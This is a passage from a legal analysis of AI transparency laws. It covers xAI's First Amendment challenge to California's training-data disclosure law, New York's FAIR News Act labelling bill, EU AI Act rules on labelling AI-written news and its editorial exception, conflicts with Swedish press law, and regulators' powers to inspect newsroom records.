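Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sued on 29 December 2025 and asked for a preliminary injunction to block enforcement of the law against it during the case. To get one, xAI had to show that it would probably win. It argued that the law compelled speech, was too vague, and took its trade secrets without compensation. Judge Jesus Bernal denied the injunction on 4 March 2026.

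Bernal first had to decide whether the summaries were commercial speech. *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, quotes his ruling at length. He thought the summaries probably qualified, even though they don't propose a sale, because they give customers facts for comparing models. A doctor, for example, might want to know whether a model was trained on medical data. xAI said that California's real aim was to root out bias and so to influence what Grok says. Bernal answered that the language about bias came from a labour federation that supported the bill, and that nothing in the statute was meant to control a model's output.

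He then applied *Central Hudson* rather than *Zauderer*. He was inclined to think the summaries factual and uncontroversial, but the Supreme Court had rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising, and this case was further from that setting than most. Under *Central Hudson*, he found it hard to believe that no customer could learn anything useful from the summaries, but he thought later evidence might show that they help customers little or that California had demanded more than it needed. He therefore found that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", but an injunction requires a likelihood.

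The other two claims also failed at this stage. xAI argued that nobody could tell what "dataset" meant, but its own complaint used the word without difficulty, which weakened the argument. Its trade-secret claim was too abstract, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that the judge criticized "generalizations and hypotheticals" in the company's arguments.

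On appeal, xAI wants strict scrutiny. California wants a more lenient test than Bernal's and calls the summaries "classic commercial speech" in its brief, quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, supports California. In *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), it argues that courts should be more lenient with laws that help accurate information about commercial products reach the public.

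A Ninth Circuit panel heard the appeal on 18 November 2026, and Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The statute is vulnerable on this point because its list of topics is open-ended. The court had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI, and AB 2013 stays in force while the appeal is pending. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad win for the company could also endanger laws that make AI developers publish their safety measures, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. But the ruling could be much narrower, because the panel only has to decide whether Bernal was right to refuse temporary relief.

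Two earlier Ninth Circuit rulings suggest what the panel will consider. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the court ruled against a California law that made social media companies report how their terms of service define and handle categories such as hate speech, extremism and misinformation (The Volokh Conspiracy, *California Social Media Platform Reporting Mandate Likely Violates the First Amendment*). In another case, it blocked a law that made online services assess the risks their products pose to children. Both laws required companies to make judgements on contested subjects. AB 2013 mostly requires them to disclose what is in their training data and where it came from, which is easier to defend.

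A free model from a university is a harder case. Bernal's reasoning depends on a market in which customers compare products. A research group that gives its model away to other researchers is barely in that market, and a court might treat its description of the data as part of its scholarship. The court would then apply strict scrutiny, even if the law is valid for xAI.

### New York's FAIR News Act

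New York's legislature went further than California and wrote a disclosure bill for news. The New York State Senate's *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* (2025) would require a conspicuous notice of AI use at the top of any item of news media content, or at the start of an audio item, if generative AI "substantially composed, authored, or otherwise created" it. Content eligible for copyright registration is exempt. "News media" covers any publication or programming with news, weather, traffic, sports or entertainment, in any medium, if people can get it in New York. That definition would cover a professor's podcast about current affairs.

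The first version, which reached the Senate in July 2025, already had the label and the copyright exception, but it required much more. A human worker with authority to approve, deny or modify the output had to review any content that AI had created "in whole or in material part", according to the New York State Assembly's matching text. Separate sections covered disclosure to news workers and workplace protections. In February 2026 the bill's sponsors, Senator Patricia Fahy and Assemblywoman Nily Rozic, said it would also keep AI systems away from journalists' sources and confidential material, according to the New York State Senate's *Fahy, Rozic Introduce NY FAIR NEWS Act to Protect Journalists* (2026).

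The New York State Senate's version of 28 May 2026 dropped all of this except the label and had no enforcement section. The sponsors added an enforcement section four days later. FastDemocracy's *Enacts the New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* records that the Senate passed the bill on 4 June and the Assembly on 5 June. The Senate vote was 53 to 7 and the Assembly vote was 130 to 1, according to The Post-Journal's *FAIR News Act heads to Hochul for signature* (2026).

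Under the enforcement section, the state attorney general can ask a court for an injunction on five days' notice, without having to prove that anyone was harmed. The court can also impose a penalty of $1,000 for a first offence and $5,000 for each later one. To prepare a case, the attorney general may take evidence, determine the facts and issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to hand over documents or testify.

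The bill never defines "substantially composed". In the Senate debate, Fahy said that spell-checking wouldn't count, but Senator George Borrello kept asking who would decide the other cases. He also feared that an attorney general could use the law for political prosecutions, and he voted no. That fear is plausible because New York's attorney general is an elected politician whom newspapers cover.

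The copyright exception supplies part of the missing definition. American copyright requires a human author, so a text written entirely by a model doesn't qualify. But Calvert notes in *Constitutional Complications with Compelling Journalists to Disclose GenAI Use* (2026) that the Copyright Office doesn't deny protection to a whole work just because its author used AI as an aid or included some AI-written material. An editor who asks a model for a 600-word match report, fixes two typos and prints it would have to add the label. In the European Union, her review and editorial responsibility would lift the labelling duty. If she rewrites half the report, she probably doesn't need the label in New York either, even if the other half contains a quotation that the model invented.

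The Writers Guild of America East, the NewsGuild of New York, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the state's main union federation backed the bill to protect workers as well as readers. Susan DeCarava, who leads the NewsGuild, argued that media executives were avoiding scrutiny by using AI secretly and that readers have a right to know. When the bill passed, the head of the Freelancers Union said in a Writers Guild of America East press release that companies shouldn't be able to replace freelancers' labour with AI "away from the public eye". Fahy said that soon after she introduced the bill, a website with no named staff or sources, which she took to be AI-generated, reported that the bill had already passed.

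Publishers and broadcasters mostly objected to state oversight of their newsrooms. Diane Kennedy of the New York News Publishers Association said the bill let the attorney general investigate how reporters gather and write stories. The New York State Broadcasters Association pointed out that liability depends on the tool used, not on whether the story is accurate. A local station could also be liable for a report from a national news service without knowing that AI had written it. R Street Institute's *A Misguided Mandate to Regulate AI in the Newsroom* (2026), an opinion article from a free-market think tank, argues that the bill would burden the smallest outlets most.

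Governor Kathy Hochul had apparently neither signed nor vetoed the bill by early December 2026. The Post-Journal wrote in June that she would probably sign it, since she had approved a law requiring advertisements to disclose AI-generated performers. On 20 November, however, she vetoed a different bill, which would have required every generative AI service to display a notice that its output "may be inaccurate". *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (Campbell, 2026) reports that two legislators had proposed it after Meta's AI made up sexual harassment allegations against them and others. Hochul called the bill inflexible. She said it would cover artistic and expressive content not intended to be factual, and might conflict with federal free-speech protections.

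If the vetoed bill worried the governor, the FAIR Act should worry her more, because it puts its notice on journalism. The vetoed notice would have appeared on the screen of a commercial product, where *Zauderer* is most likely to apply, and some services, including ChatGPT, already show one voluntarily. Besides signing or vetoing the FAIR Act, she could approve it in exchange for amendments. Clark (2026) reports in *Full list*, a newsletter on state politics, that she approved at least five of the 61 bills she decided in November after lawmakers agreed to amend them the following year. A similar deal could narrow the FAIR Act before anyone has to defend it in court.

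### Whether the label would survive

Publishers have First Amendment rights even when a machine writes the text, so a supporter of the bill can't argue that nobody's freedom is at stake just because machines have no such rights. *Tornillo* protects the choice of what to print, and newspapers have always printed material that their own staff didn't write.

Supporters could also argue that a newspaper is a product and that readers deserve to know how it was made, which is close to Bernal's reasoning about AI models. But a newspaper's product is fully protected speech, and the notice would go at the top of the article, where it can't be separated from the news below. North Carolina lost *Riley* because of the same problem. The Act also binds news media but not companies and political campaigns that publish machine-written text, so it conflicts with the rule against singling out the press. Calvert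 concludes that strict scrutiny would apply, and he is very probably right.

Besides the footnote about professional fundraisers, the state could cite *Lewis Publishing Co. v. Morgan* (1913). In that case the Supreme Court upheld a law that required newspapers using cheap second-class postage to mark paid articles as "advertisement" and publish their owners' names. The marking rule is more than a century old, has done the press no obvious harm, and is the best historical parallel for a label disclosing where a text came from. But the Court treated the requirements as conditions of a postal subsidy, decades before it began to enforce the First Amendment seriously, and New York is offering publishers nothing in return for labeling.

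Under strict scrutiny, the state would need a compelling reason for the label. The Act's findings state that the government has a strong interest in "the preservation of human news work". Protecting jobs is a respectable reason for a labour law, but courts are unlikely to find it compelling enough to justify requiring a notice on a publisher's article. The findings also state that AI content contains falsehoods and plagiarises. In California, xAI had to rely on a supporter's testimony for its claim about the state's motives, but a publisher in New York could quote the statute. The publisher would argue that the label is a warning despite its neutral wording, because the legislature chose it to steer readers away from one way of producing news.

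Accuracy is a better reason, but the Act is poorly designed to promote it. The Act requires a label on an accurate AI-written weather summary but not on a false story by a human or on the half-rewritten match report with its invented quotation. The exception for copyrightable work helps the state by keeping the burden small, but it also leaves out many of the stories in which a model's errors could reach readers. Calvert also doubts that labels would do much for trust. He cites a Pew survey in which 57% of Americans had little confidence in journalists to act in the public's interest, with Republicans far more distrustful than Democrats. Those attitudes probably have little to do with AI.

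Even if a court treated the label as commercial disclosure, New York might struggle to defend it. In *International Dairy Foods v. Amestoy* (1996), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, ruled against a Vermont law requiring labels on milk from cows treated with a growth hormone. Vermont argued that people wanted to know, without claiming that the milk was unsafe, and the court held that consumer curiosity alone wasn't enough. The same court has since read that case narrowly and upheld disclosures with a practical purpose, such as calorie counts in restaurants. New York would have to show that the label protects readers from error, which again raises the question of accuracy.

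The Act's wording would also cause problems. Calvert argues that "substantially" is too vague to tell a newsroom when it must add the label, and that it leaves the attorney general to decide. A court could make the Act clearer, but also narrower, by reading the word together with the copyright exception, so that only text without meaningful human authorship needs a label.

The Act's failure to specify who is responsible is harder to defend. Read literally, the sentence places the duty to label on the content itself. It doesn't make clear whether the writer, the publisher or the station that rebroadcasts the item must add the label, and it doesn't require that they know AI was involved. The Supreme Court held in *Smith v. California* (1959) that a state can't punish a bookseller for an obscene book without proof that he knew what was in it, because booksellers would otherwise stock only what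 they had read. A local station that takes a hundred items a day from news agencies is in much the same position.

The attorney general's powers raise the problem that troubled the court in *McManus*, though less sharply. Maryland's board could demand files whenever it liked, whereas a subpoena is aimed at a particular suspected violation and the publisher can ask a judge to cancel it. But the copyright exception makes the inquiry more intrusive, because the publisher would have to show the state the drafts, prompts and edits to prove that a human did enough of the writing. A routine question about one label could therefore expose much of a reporter's work.

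A court would probably strike down the label requirement for an ordinary newspaper, then, which would leave the penalties and subpoenas with nothing to enforce. The Act's valid parts are meant to survive if others are struck down, so a judge who accepted the label could still limit the subpoenas. The state has its best chance against an anonymous website that publishes unedited machine text under invented bylines. A court might uphold the Act in that one application because the label would correct a real deception.

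Some of the provisions the sponsors removed had better prospects. A duty to tell employees which AI tools their employer uses is workplace regulation, and it would probably be upheld if it covered all employers. The human-review duty would have been the most vulnerable, because it banned publication until an approved kind of person had looked at the text. New York could also target deception directly. A publisher that sells subscriptions by promising human reporters is making a commercial claim, and if the claim is false, the state can punish the publisher or require a factual correction in the advertisement.

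Scholars differ about laws like this partly because they disagree about whom the First Amendment is for. Under *Tornillo*, a forced sentence injures the editor even when it is true and short. *Zauderer* focuses on the audience and whether people end up better informed. The Knight Institute applies the *Zauderer* approach to AI products, where the speaker is a company describing what it sells, while Calvert applies the *Tornillo* approach to journalism. These positions are compatible. The disagreement is over cases in between, such as a newspaper's own chatbot, and over whether "AI wrote this" is a plain fact or an official hint that the text is unreliable. Sokhansanj and Arnold think courts may already be treating disclosures that explain how a product works more favorably than those that undercut the seller's message. An AI label could plausibly be either kind.

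The Ninth Circuit's decision won't bind New York's courts, and even a complete victory for California wouldn't show that the FAIR Act's label is constitutional. This is because AB 2013 makes a company describe its product on its own website, whereas the FAIR Act would make an editor put a sentence required by the state above a news story.

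## Labelling AI-written news in the European Union

Article 50(4) of the European Union's AI Act has required labels on AI-written news since 2 August 2026. Unlike New York's FAIR News Act, it waives the label if a person has checked the text and someone takes responsibility for it. Whether an article needs a label therefore depends on how the newsroom works as well as on which tool it used. Much of the debate has been about how an editor can prove to a public authority that she read an article.

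### Two duties and one exception

Article 50(4) also covers deepfakes. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make or alter an image, recording or video that amounts to a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. This duty and the duty to label text both have an exception for uses that the law authorises for fighting crime. The editorial exception applies only to text, so an editor who has checked a cloned voice must still label it.

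The Act defines a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The European Commission reads "existing" broadly in its July guidelines, so a realistic face that belongs to nobody can count. Content can be a deepfake even if the publisher doesn't intend to deceive anyone. For example, a podcast in which AI clones the voices of a newspaper's regular presenters to discuss the news is a deepfake. Heavy AI editing of the background of a news photograph may also count. Colour correction doesn't, and neither does an AI picture of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower, because nobody would believe it.

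A publisher must disclose a deepfake even in an evidently satirical, artistic or fictional work, but may do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. Under the guidelines, content that both informs and amuses counts as informative. A magazine could therefore use a discreet notice for an obviously satirical AI video of a minister, but would need the ordinary label if it used the same video to illustrate a report on defence spending.

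The text duty covers anything that a fairly large and open-ended group of readers can reach, including articles behind a paywall. "Public interest" includes politics, justice, health, the environment, consumer safety and science. The guidelines give as examples an AI summary of a reporter's article on a town council decision and a lifestyle website's comparison of diets for a particular disease. The duty doesn't cover a news summary that a chatbot, including a newspaper's own, writes for a single user, because the summary isn't published. Another part of Article 50 requires the chatbot's provider to make sure users know they are talking to a machine.

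Only deployers have to apply the label. A local station that broadcasts a news agency's AI-written report without having used the AI itself isn't a deployer and breaks no rule in the Act. New York's bill doesn't make clear whether such a station is covered. The Act's exemption for personal use applies even to a deepfake that someone posts on social media.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a voluntary guide to compliance, says the label should show the capital letters "AI" and may appear near the headline. A publisher may label only the part that AI wrote. The Commission offers free icons with the words "generated" or "modified", because people in user tests noticed and understood an icon better when it included a word. The icons don't indicate whether the text is reliable, which isn't the label's purpose under the code.

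The maximum fine for large companies is 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower. A media group with a turnover of 2 billion euros could therefore owe up to 60 million euros, a local paper with a turnover of 4 million euros up to 120,000, and a freelancer who takes in 40,000 euros a year up to 1,200. Authorities must also consider how serious the breach was and whether it was deliberate. The Act lets each member state decide to what extent public bodies can be fined, so a state university might not face a fine.

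### What counts as review

The exception requires human review or editorial control, as well as editorial responsibility. The Act doesn't define these terms, so the guidelines are important. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), dated 20 July, 13 days before the rule took effect, postpones the guidelines' application until they are formally adopted in all languages. By 5 November the Commission's official web page, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), described them as adopted and offered them in 23 languages, with only Romanian missing.

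According to the European Commission, human review means that someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement deliberately examines the substance of the text. Editorial control means that a responsible editor can approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, and actually does so when needed. Both include checking facts. Spell-checks, automated reviews, quick sign-offs and editorial policies that nobody applies are not enough. If one AI system writes an article, another edits it and a person corrects only the grammar, the publisher has to label it.

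Fact-checking is a demanding minimum, since many newspapers don't check routine copy line by line when a reporter wrote it. An editor who reads an AI-drafted council report for sense and libel, but doesn't compare it with the minutes, may fall short even if she has checked it as carefully as she checks her own reporters' work. A language model can invent a councillor's remark in prose that reads well, which is a good reason for the stricter standard. But the guidelines aren't binding, and a publisher could argue in court that "editorial control" in the Act means the control that editors ordinarily exercise.

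If AI changes the substance of a text after the editor has approved it, the exception no longer applies. A newsroom that adds AI summaries at the last minute, or has AI translate finished articles for another edition, needs someone to review the summaries or translations as well.

Editorial responsibility means ultimate legal responsibility for the publication. The guidelines add that the public should be able to easily find the identity and contact details of the responsible person or organisation. Article 50(4) doesn't mention this, and the Media and Journalism Research Center, an independent research organisation, thinks the law itself doesn't appear to require it. An outlet that hides its editor's identity could rely on the article's wording, but it would still have to persuade an authority that will probably follow the guidelines.

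### The dispute over proof

Independent experts wrote the first draft of the code of practice, which the European Commission (2025) published in December, and it asked for a good deal of paperwork. Measure 5.3 required anyone relying on the exception to keep "minimal documentation" that identified the person with editorial responsibility, described the staff and procedures for review, and gave the date of each review and approval. It also had to include a reference to the final version, such as a file name or web address. Together, the dates and references would have amounted to a log of every AI-assisted article on a matter of public interest.

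The Swedish Union of Journalists and the Norwegian Union of Journalists, both from countries with strong press-freedom laws, objected to making publishers document their procedures before they could use an exemption written for journalism. In *Safeguarding Editorial Independence in the AI Act*, they argue that law and press ethics already govern editorial control, and that the requirement could let the state oversee editorial decisions indirectly. The unions also thought it would undermine the exemption for journalism in data-protection law. They proposed instead that authorities presume editorial control at certain outlets that already bear legal responsibility for what they publish.

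The log would have been a small burden, because publishing software often records dates and file names anyway. The unions' stronger objection is that an authority might ask to see it, and could learn a lot about how a newsroom works from a dated list of the articles that AI helped to write. But their own proposal has a weakness, because a publisher's liability for an article doesn't show that anybody read it.

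The second draft, which the European Commission (2026) published in March, no longer asked for the date of review or the reference to the final version. It kept the phrase "minimal documentation" but let media organisations rely on their existing processes. The final code of June 2026 relaxed the requirements further. Media service providers, the EU term for professional media organisations with editorial responsibility, may apply their existing review procedures if they are already subject to editorial standards and to media regulation or self-regulation. Other signatories need a policy that identifies whoever holds editorial responsibility and describes the measures and staff used for review, but they don't have to document individual reviews. The code also states that these provisions may not affect media freedom, editorial independence or the protection of sources.

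The unions therefore got almost everything they wanted on paperwork, and organisations outside the media benefited too. But the unions didn't get the presumption, so a newspaper's existing procedures still have to amount to real review, and an authority may ask how they work.

Publishers don't have to sign the code, which the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) calls an adequate, voluntary way to show compliance. Those who don't sign have to explain how they comply, for instance by comparing their own measures with the code's, and can expect more requests for information. Authorities may also count adherence to the code in a publisher's favour when setting fines. Media service providers are in a better position because the guidelines let them rely on their existing editorial processes and don't mention signing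 for them. How much an authority can demand from a newsroom that refuses to cooperate depends on the authority's inspection powers.

### Journals, preprints and press offices

A scientific development can be a matter of public interest, so the duty to label AI-written text can apply to academic publishing. The European Commission names peer review as an example of human review. It also accepts an AI-altered academic blog without a label if colleagues have reviewed it and the research centre that runs it holds editorial responsibility. Peer review should therefore exempt a journal from labelling a partly AI-written article on vaccine safety.

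Journals can still lose the exception. The minimum review includes fact-checking, but referees often judge the method and argument without looking up every reference, and invented references are common in AI-written text. A publisher that runs accepted articles through an AI editing tool also needs someone to check any change of substance. A journal that signs the code will probably need a written policy, which newspapers can do without, because the EU law that defines media service providers uses copyright law's definition of a press publication, which excludes scientific journals.

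The guidelines' examples don't include preprints, which are papers that researchers post online before peer review. The websites that host preprints usually screen them only lightly, which isn't a review of substance, but Article 50(4) doesn't require the reviewer to be someone other than the author. One example of a text that needs a label is an AI-generated, self-published book on climate change that no competent person reviewed, which suggests that the problem is the lack of review rather than self-publication. An epidemiologist who checks every claim in her AI-drafted preprint and takes responsibility for it therefore has a good argument that it needs no label, unlike a colleague who pastes in a model's literature review unread.

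It is less clear who is responsible for labelling a preprint. Employees aren't separate deployers while they act under their organisation's instructions and control. That condition fits a reporter, or a professor who writes a course description, better than a professor who writes up her own research. If she is the deployer, she is responsible for the label. If the university is nevertheless the deployer, its compliance depends on checks that it can hardly supervise without interfering in her work.

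University press offices aren't among the examples either, but a press release about a drug trial on the university's website clearly informs the public. The guidelines accept a safety warning approved by a public official and a company's sustainability report reviewed by its compliance staff. By analogy, the press release should be exempt from labelling if someone who understands the trial checks it and the university takes responsibility for it. A press officer who edits the model's wording without consulting the researchers probably doesn't know enough about the trial to check it.

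### A nominal editor and a careful freelancer

If a website published 300 AI-written articles a day on local politics, and its named responsible editor only clicked "approve" on each one, the guidelines would require a label on every article, because cursory approval doesn't qualify for the exception. But readers couldn't tell that a label was missing because, as the Media and Journalism Research Center points out, an unlabelled article may be written by a human, outside the rule's scope or within the exception. The Center's study of European newsrooms doesn't assess compliance, because outsiders can't see the editorial process and tools for detecting AI text are unreliable.

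A regulator could test the editor's claim to have reviewed every article by calculating how much time he had for each. With 300 articles in an eight-hour day, he has 96 seconds per article, too little to check the facts of a council report. If the site cut its output to 30 articles, he would have 16 minutes for each, and his claim would be hard to disprove without records. The log in the first draft wouldn't have solved this problem, since an editor in name only can enter dates as easily as he can click a button. It would mainly have burdened the newsrooms that fill in their logs honestly.

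Suppose a freelance reporter uses a model to draft an article for her own newsletter from court records, checks every sentence against them, and takes legal responsibility for the result. Under the wording of the Act, she should not have to label the article, because one natural person can both do the review and hold editorial responsibility.

In practice she is worse off than a staff reporter who did the same work. Unless she is subject to a press council or a similar body, she can't use the code's shortcut for media, so she needs a written policy if she signs the code and an explanation of her own methods if she doesn't. None of the guidelines' examples of sufficient review involves a writer checking her own draft. Since she can't be sure that her own review is enough, she might add the label to be safe. Readers would then see a label on her carefully checked article but not on the website's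 300 articles.

### Two other ways to draw the line

Data-protection law protects journalists according to the purpose of their work. Article 85 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires member states to reconcile privacy with free expression, including by exempting journalism and academic, artistic and literary expression from many of the regulation's rules where necessary. The Court of Justice had already interpreted "journalistic purposes" under the directive that the GDPR replaced.

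*Satamedia* (2008) concerned a Finnish company that collected public tax records and printed the names and incomes of about 1.2 million people in a newspaper. A related company, Satamedia, let anyone look up a person's tax details by text message. The Court held that such activities could count as journalism if their only object was to disclose information, opinions or ideas to the public, regardless of the medium or any profit motive. The privilege wasn't limited to media companies.

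*Buivids* (2019) extended this reasoning to an amateur. Sergejs Buivids filmed Latvian police officers while he gave a statement at a police station, and posted the video on YouTube. He said he wanted to expose unlawful conduct. The Court held that he did not have to be a professional journalist to rely on the journalistic exemption, but that not everything people post online is journalism. It left the Latvian court to decide whether his sole purpose was to inform the public.

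The freelancer would easily pass this test, but the website with the nominal editor might pass too, because it also publishes information for the public. The test would make the label almost pointless, because the text duty applies only to text published to inform the public, and an exemption for everyone with that purpose would cover nearly every article within the duty. The test does have a limit, since Finland's highest administrative court decided in 2009 that publishing the tax data in bulk wasn't journalism, and the European Court of Human Rights accepted the resulting ban in 2017. A court might reach a similar conclusion about bulk AI text, but only after a long dispute over what journalism is.

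Under Article 18 of the European Media Freedom Act, media service providers can declare to very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, that they are editorially independent and subject to media regulation or recognised self-regulation. They must also declare that they don't publish AI-generated content without human review or editorial control. If the platform accepts the declaration, it normally has to give reasons and allow 24 hours for a reply before it removes or restricts the provider's content for breaking its terms. Most of this EU regulation has applied since 8 August 2025, according to Konstitutionsutskottet, the Swedish parliament's constitutional committee.

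| Rule | What the publisher must show | Who judges first | What the publisher gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 50(4) | Someone reviewed the text, and someone holds editorial responsibility | The publisher, then the market surveillance authority | No label on the text |
| GDPR, Article 85 | The purpose is journalism | The publisher, then a data-protection authority or court | Relief from many privacy rules |
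| Media Freedom Act, Article 18 | Independence, outside standards and human control of AI content | The platform | Reasons and time to reply before removal |

The Swedish and Norwegian unions cited Article 18 as proof that EU law can identify responsible media as a group. Article 18 would exclude a website whose editor reviews nothing, but only if the site told the truth in its declaration. A platform can't check what happens in a newsroom any better than a regulator can, and it has less reason to try. A careful freelancer would not qualify if she belonged to no regulatory or self-regulatory scheme.

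Of the three approaches to labelling, the AI Act's seems the best because it depends on how each text was handled, so a careful freelancer can fairly claim an exemption and a careless website cannot. Its weakness is that an authority can rarely verify how a text was handled. The code tries to make up for this by relying on the oversight that some outlets already have from a media regulator or press council, which does give readers somewhere to complain. But a freelancer without such oversight has to produce explanations even if she checks her work just as carefully.

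### Sweden's media laws against an EU regulation

Tidningsutgivarna's *Anpassningar till AI-förordningen* (2026), the Swedish newspaper publishers' response to a government inquiry on the AI Act, argues that the labelling duty can't apply to media protected by Sweden's two fundamental laws on the media. Applying it would first require a constitutional amendment adding a clause that lets other legislation regulate labelling. Such clauses already exist for some subjects, including alcohol and tobacco advertising.

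The publishers have a strong case under Swedish law. A fine for an unlabelled article would punish a newspaper for how it published something, and the principle of exclusivity does not allow a market surveillance authority to do that.

Under EU law, EU rules take precedence over conflicting national law. The Court of Justice established this primacy in *Costa v ENEL* (1964) and applied it even against fundamental rights in a national constitution in *Internationale Handelsgesellschaft* (1970). In *Melloni* (2013) it allowed member states to apply stronger national protection of rights, but only if this doesn't compromise the primacy, unity and effectiveness of EU law. When Sweden negotiated its accession, it declared that public access to official records and the protection of people who inform the media remained fundamental principles of its constitution. The existing members replied that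 they took it for granted that Sweden would fully comply with Community law in this respect.

The publishers could answer that Sweden's constitution lets parliament transfer powers to the EU only if this leaves the basic principles of Swedish government intact. The EU's protection of rights must also match that of Sweden's constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights. A Swedish court might in theory decide that parliament never transferred the power to regulate newspaper content to the EU. That would put it in open conflict with the Court of Justice, so judges would try hard to find another solution first.

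Sweden avoided this conflict over privacy because Article 85 of the GDPR allows national exemptions. Sweden's data-protection statute provides that the GDPR doesn't apply where it would conflict with the two media laws. Article 50(4) of the AI Act gives the press an editorial exception but doesn't provide for national exemptions, so Sweden can't simply widen the exception by statute.

A generous reading of the exception would remove most of the conflict. A Swedish periodical's responsible editor answers for its contents in court, which clearly satisfies the condition of editorial responsibility. But Swedish law holds the editor liable whether or not he read the article, while the Commission expects someone to have examined its substance. A newspaper with a responsible editor could therefore print an AI article that nobody had read and meet the requirements of the Swedish system, but it would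 still have to label the article under the EU rule. The conflict over deepfakes is harder to resolve, because they must be labelled even if an editor has reviewed them. The publishers' response contains little about deepfakes, although an AI-made news photograph in a printed paper would bring the two systems into the most direct conflict.

The publishers also ask who would decide which media qualify for the exception. Utredningen om AI-förordningen (2025), the government inquiry, proposed making the telecoms regulator, PTS, mainly responsible for Article 50. The publishers want Mediemyndigheten, the media authority, to supervise the text duty. KLYS (2026), a federation of artists' and writers' organisations, agrees and reports that the journalists' union does too. A media authority would know more about newsrooms and probably make fewer mistakes. But a state body would still decide whether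 an editor worked hard enough, which was the unions' original objection.

Other Swedish bodies see the labels as protection. Myndigheten för psykologiskt försvar (2026), the agency that works against foreign disinformation, called the labelling of deepfakes and certain AI-written text central to its field. The publishers also want the state to treat AI-driven disinformation as a threat to society, but they object to applying the rule to responsible media.

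Sweden's legislation was still a proposal when these comments arrived in February and March 2026. Setterwalls' *A brief update on Sweden's adaptations to the AI Act* (2025) explains that the inquiry, which reported in October 2025, recommended a national law to supplement the AI Act, which applies directly. The national law would name the authorities and set out the sanctions. Advokatsamfundet, the Swedish bar association, approved of a clear list of punishable breaches but worried that the list refers to the AI Act in its original wording and could become outdated as the EU amends the Act. The EU had already amended it by July 2026.

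The labelling duty could take effect before the Swedish law, but an authority needs a clear legal power to impose fines. EU law can therefore require a Swedish newspaper to label AI-written news while it remains uncertain which Swedish authority, if any, may punish it for not doing so.

Amending the fundamental laws would settle the domestic side of the dispute, but slowly. Sweden held a general election in September 2026, and an amendment that hadn't passed its first vote by then would ordinarily have to wait until after the 2030 election for its second. The question could reach the Court of Justice sooner if an authority fined a Swedish publisher and the publisher appealed.

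## Records and inspections in newsrooms and laboratories

A log can show how somebody produced an article, while a label gives readers only one fact about the finished piece. Logs and review notes can also hold more sensitive material than the advertising files in *McManus* did. A reporter who pastes interview notes into a chatbot and asks for a summary leaves a copy of the notes in the system's history, usually with the time and her account name. A chemist who asks the chatbot to check a synthesis leaves an unpublished idea there. Review notes can be just as revealing, because an editor may point to a source by writing "ask the clerk in planning about this figure" beside a paragraph.

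### Keeping records and handing them over

A record endangers a source only if somebody keeps it and somebody else can demand it. EU law has separate rules for each.

The AI Act's duty to keep logs for at least six months, which binds the department but not the newspaper, doesn't apply yet. An amending regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the high-risk duties. For systems that are high-risk because of their area of use, such as admissions, the log duty now starts on 2 December 2027, according to the Institute's page on Article 26. The amending regulation also confirms that EU law on personal data, privacy and confidential communications applies to personal data processed under the Act. The six-month minimum doesn't apply if other EU or national law provides otherwise, according to the European Commission's text of Article 26.

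Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events that help trace malfunctions and risks, but for most systems it doesn't require the full text of every prompt. Commercial chatbots often store whole conversations anyway, for the user's convenience. A newsroom's most dangerous records therefore tend to be ones that no law requires it to keep.

The power to demand records comes from a 2019 EU regulation on market surveillance, which lawmakers wrote mainly with physical products such as toys and machines in mind. Article 74 of the AI Act extends it to AI systems and treats deployers as "economic operators", so inspectors can use it on a newspaper or a university. EUR-Lex (2024), the EU's legal database, lists the minimum powers in Article 14(4) of the regulation. An authority may:

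- order an operator to hand over relevant documents, data and information on compliance, in any format and wherever the operator stores them, and take copies
- inspect without notice, and enter any premises that the operator uses for business or professional purposes in order to obtain evidence
- start an investigation on its own initiative
- order the removal of online content, a warning to users or the blocking of a site, if nothing else would eliminate a serious risk.

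Other provisions limit these powers. Article 14(2) requires authorities to use them proportionately and to respect the Charter and national principles of media freedom. The operator normally gets at least ten working days to respond before a decision. Article 78 of the AI Act lets authorities request only data that are strictly necessary. But under Article 14(3), each member state chooses whether its inspectors act on their own authority or must first ask a court, so the regulation itself doesn't guarantee that a judge will consider an inspection of a newspaper beforehand.

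A demand for information can also start abroad. Under Article 22, an authority that can't obtain information may ask its counterpart in the country that can enforce access to it. The counterpart may refuse if the request doesn't show why the information is necessary, or if complying would substantially impair its own work. Press freedom isn't a listed ground for refusal, but the counterpart must still respect press freedom when using its own powers.

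### Subpoenas and searches in American newsrooms

American courts make it fairly easy for officials to see a publisher's business records. In *Oklahoma Press v. Walling* (1946), the federal wage administrator was investigating whether two newspaper companies were obeying the law on pay and working hours. He subpoenaed the Oklahoma company's time sheets and payroll since October 1938. He also sought papers showing whether the company traded news and advertising across state lines, because the law covered only businesses involved in interstate commerce.

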